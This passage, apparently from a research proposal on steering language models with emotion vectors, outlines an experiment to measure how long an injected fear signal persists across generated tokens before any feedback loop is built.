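None of them reads an emotion from the hidden states, lets it build up or fade over many tokens, and writes the result back in. Before building such a loop, a researcher would need to know how long an emotion lasts without it. She could add a fear vector for a few tokens, stop, and then track the fear score, once with the model free to write and once with the text held fixed. The difference would show how much of the fear persists through the words the model writes. She could then turn on weak feedback and increase it slowly, using random vectors of the same length as a control. Raters who see only the text would judge whether the fear lasts.
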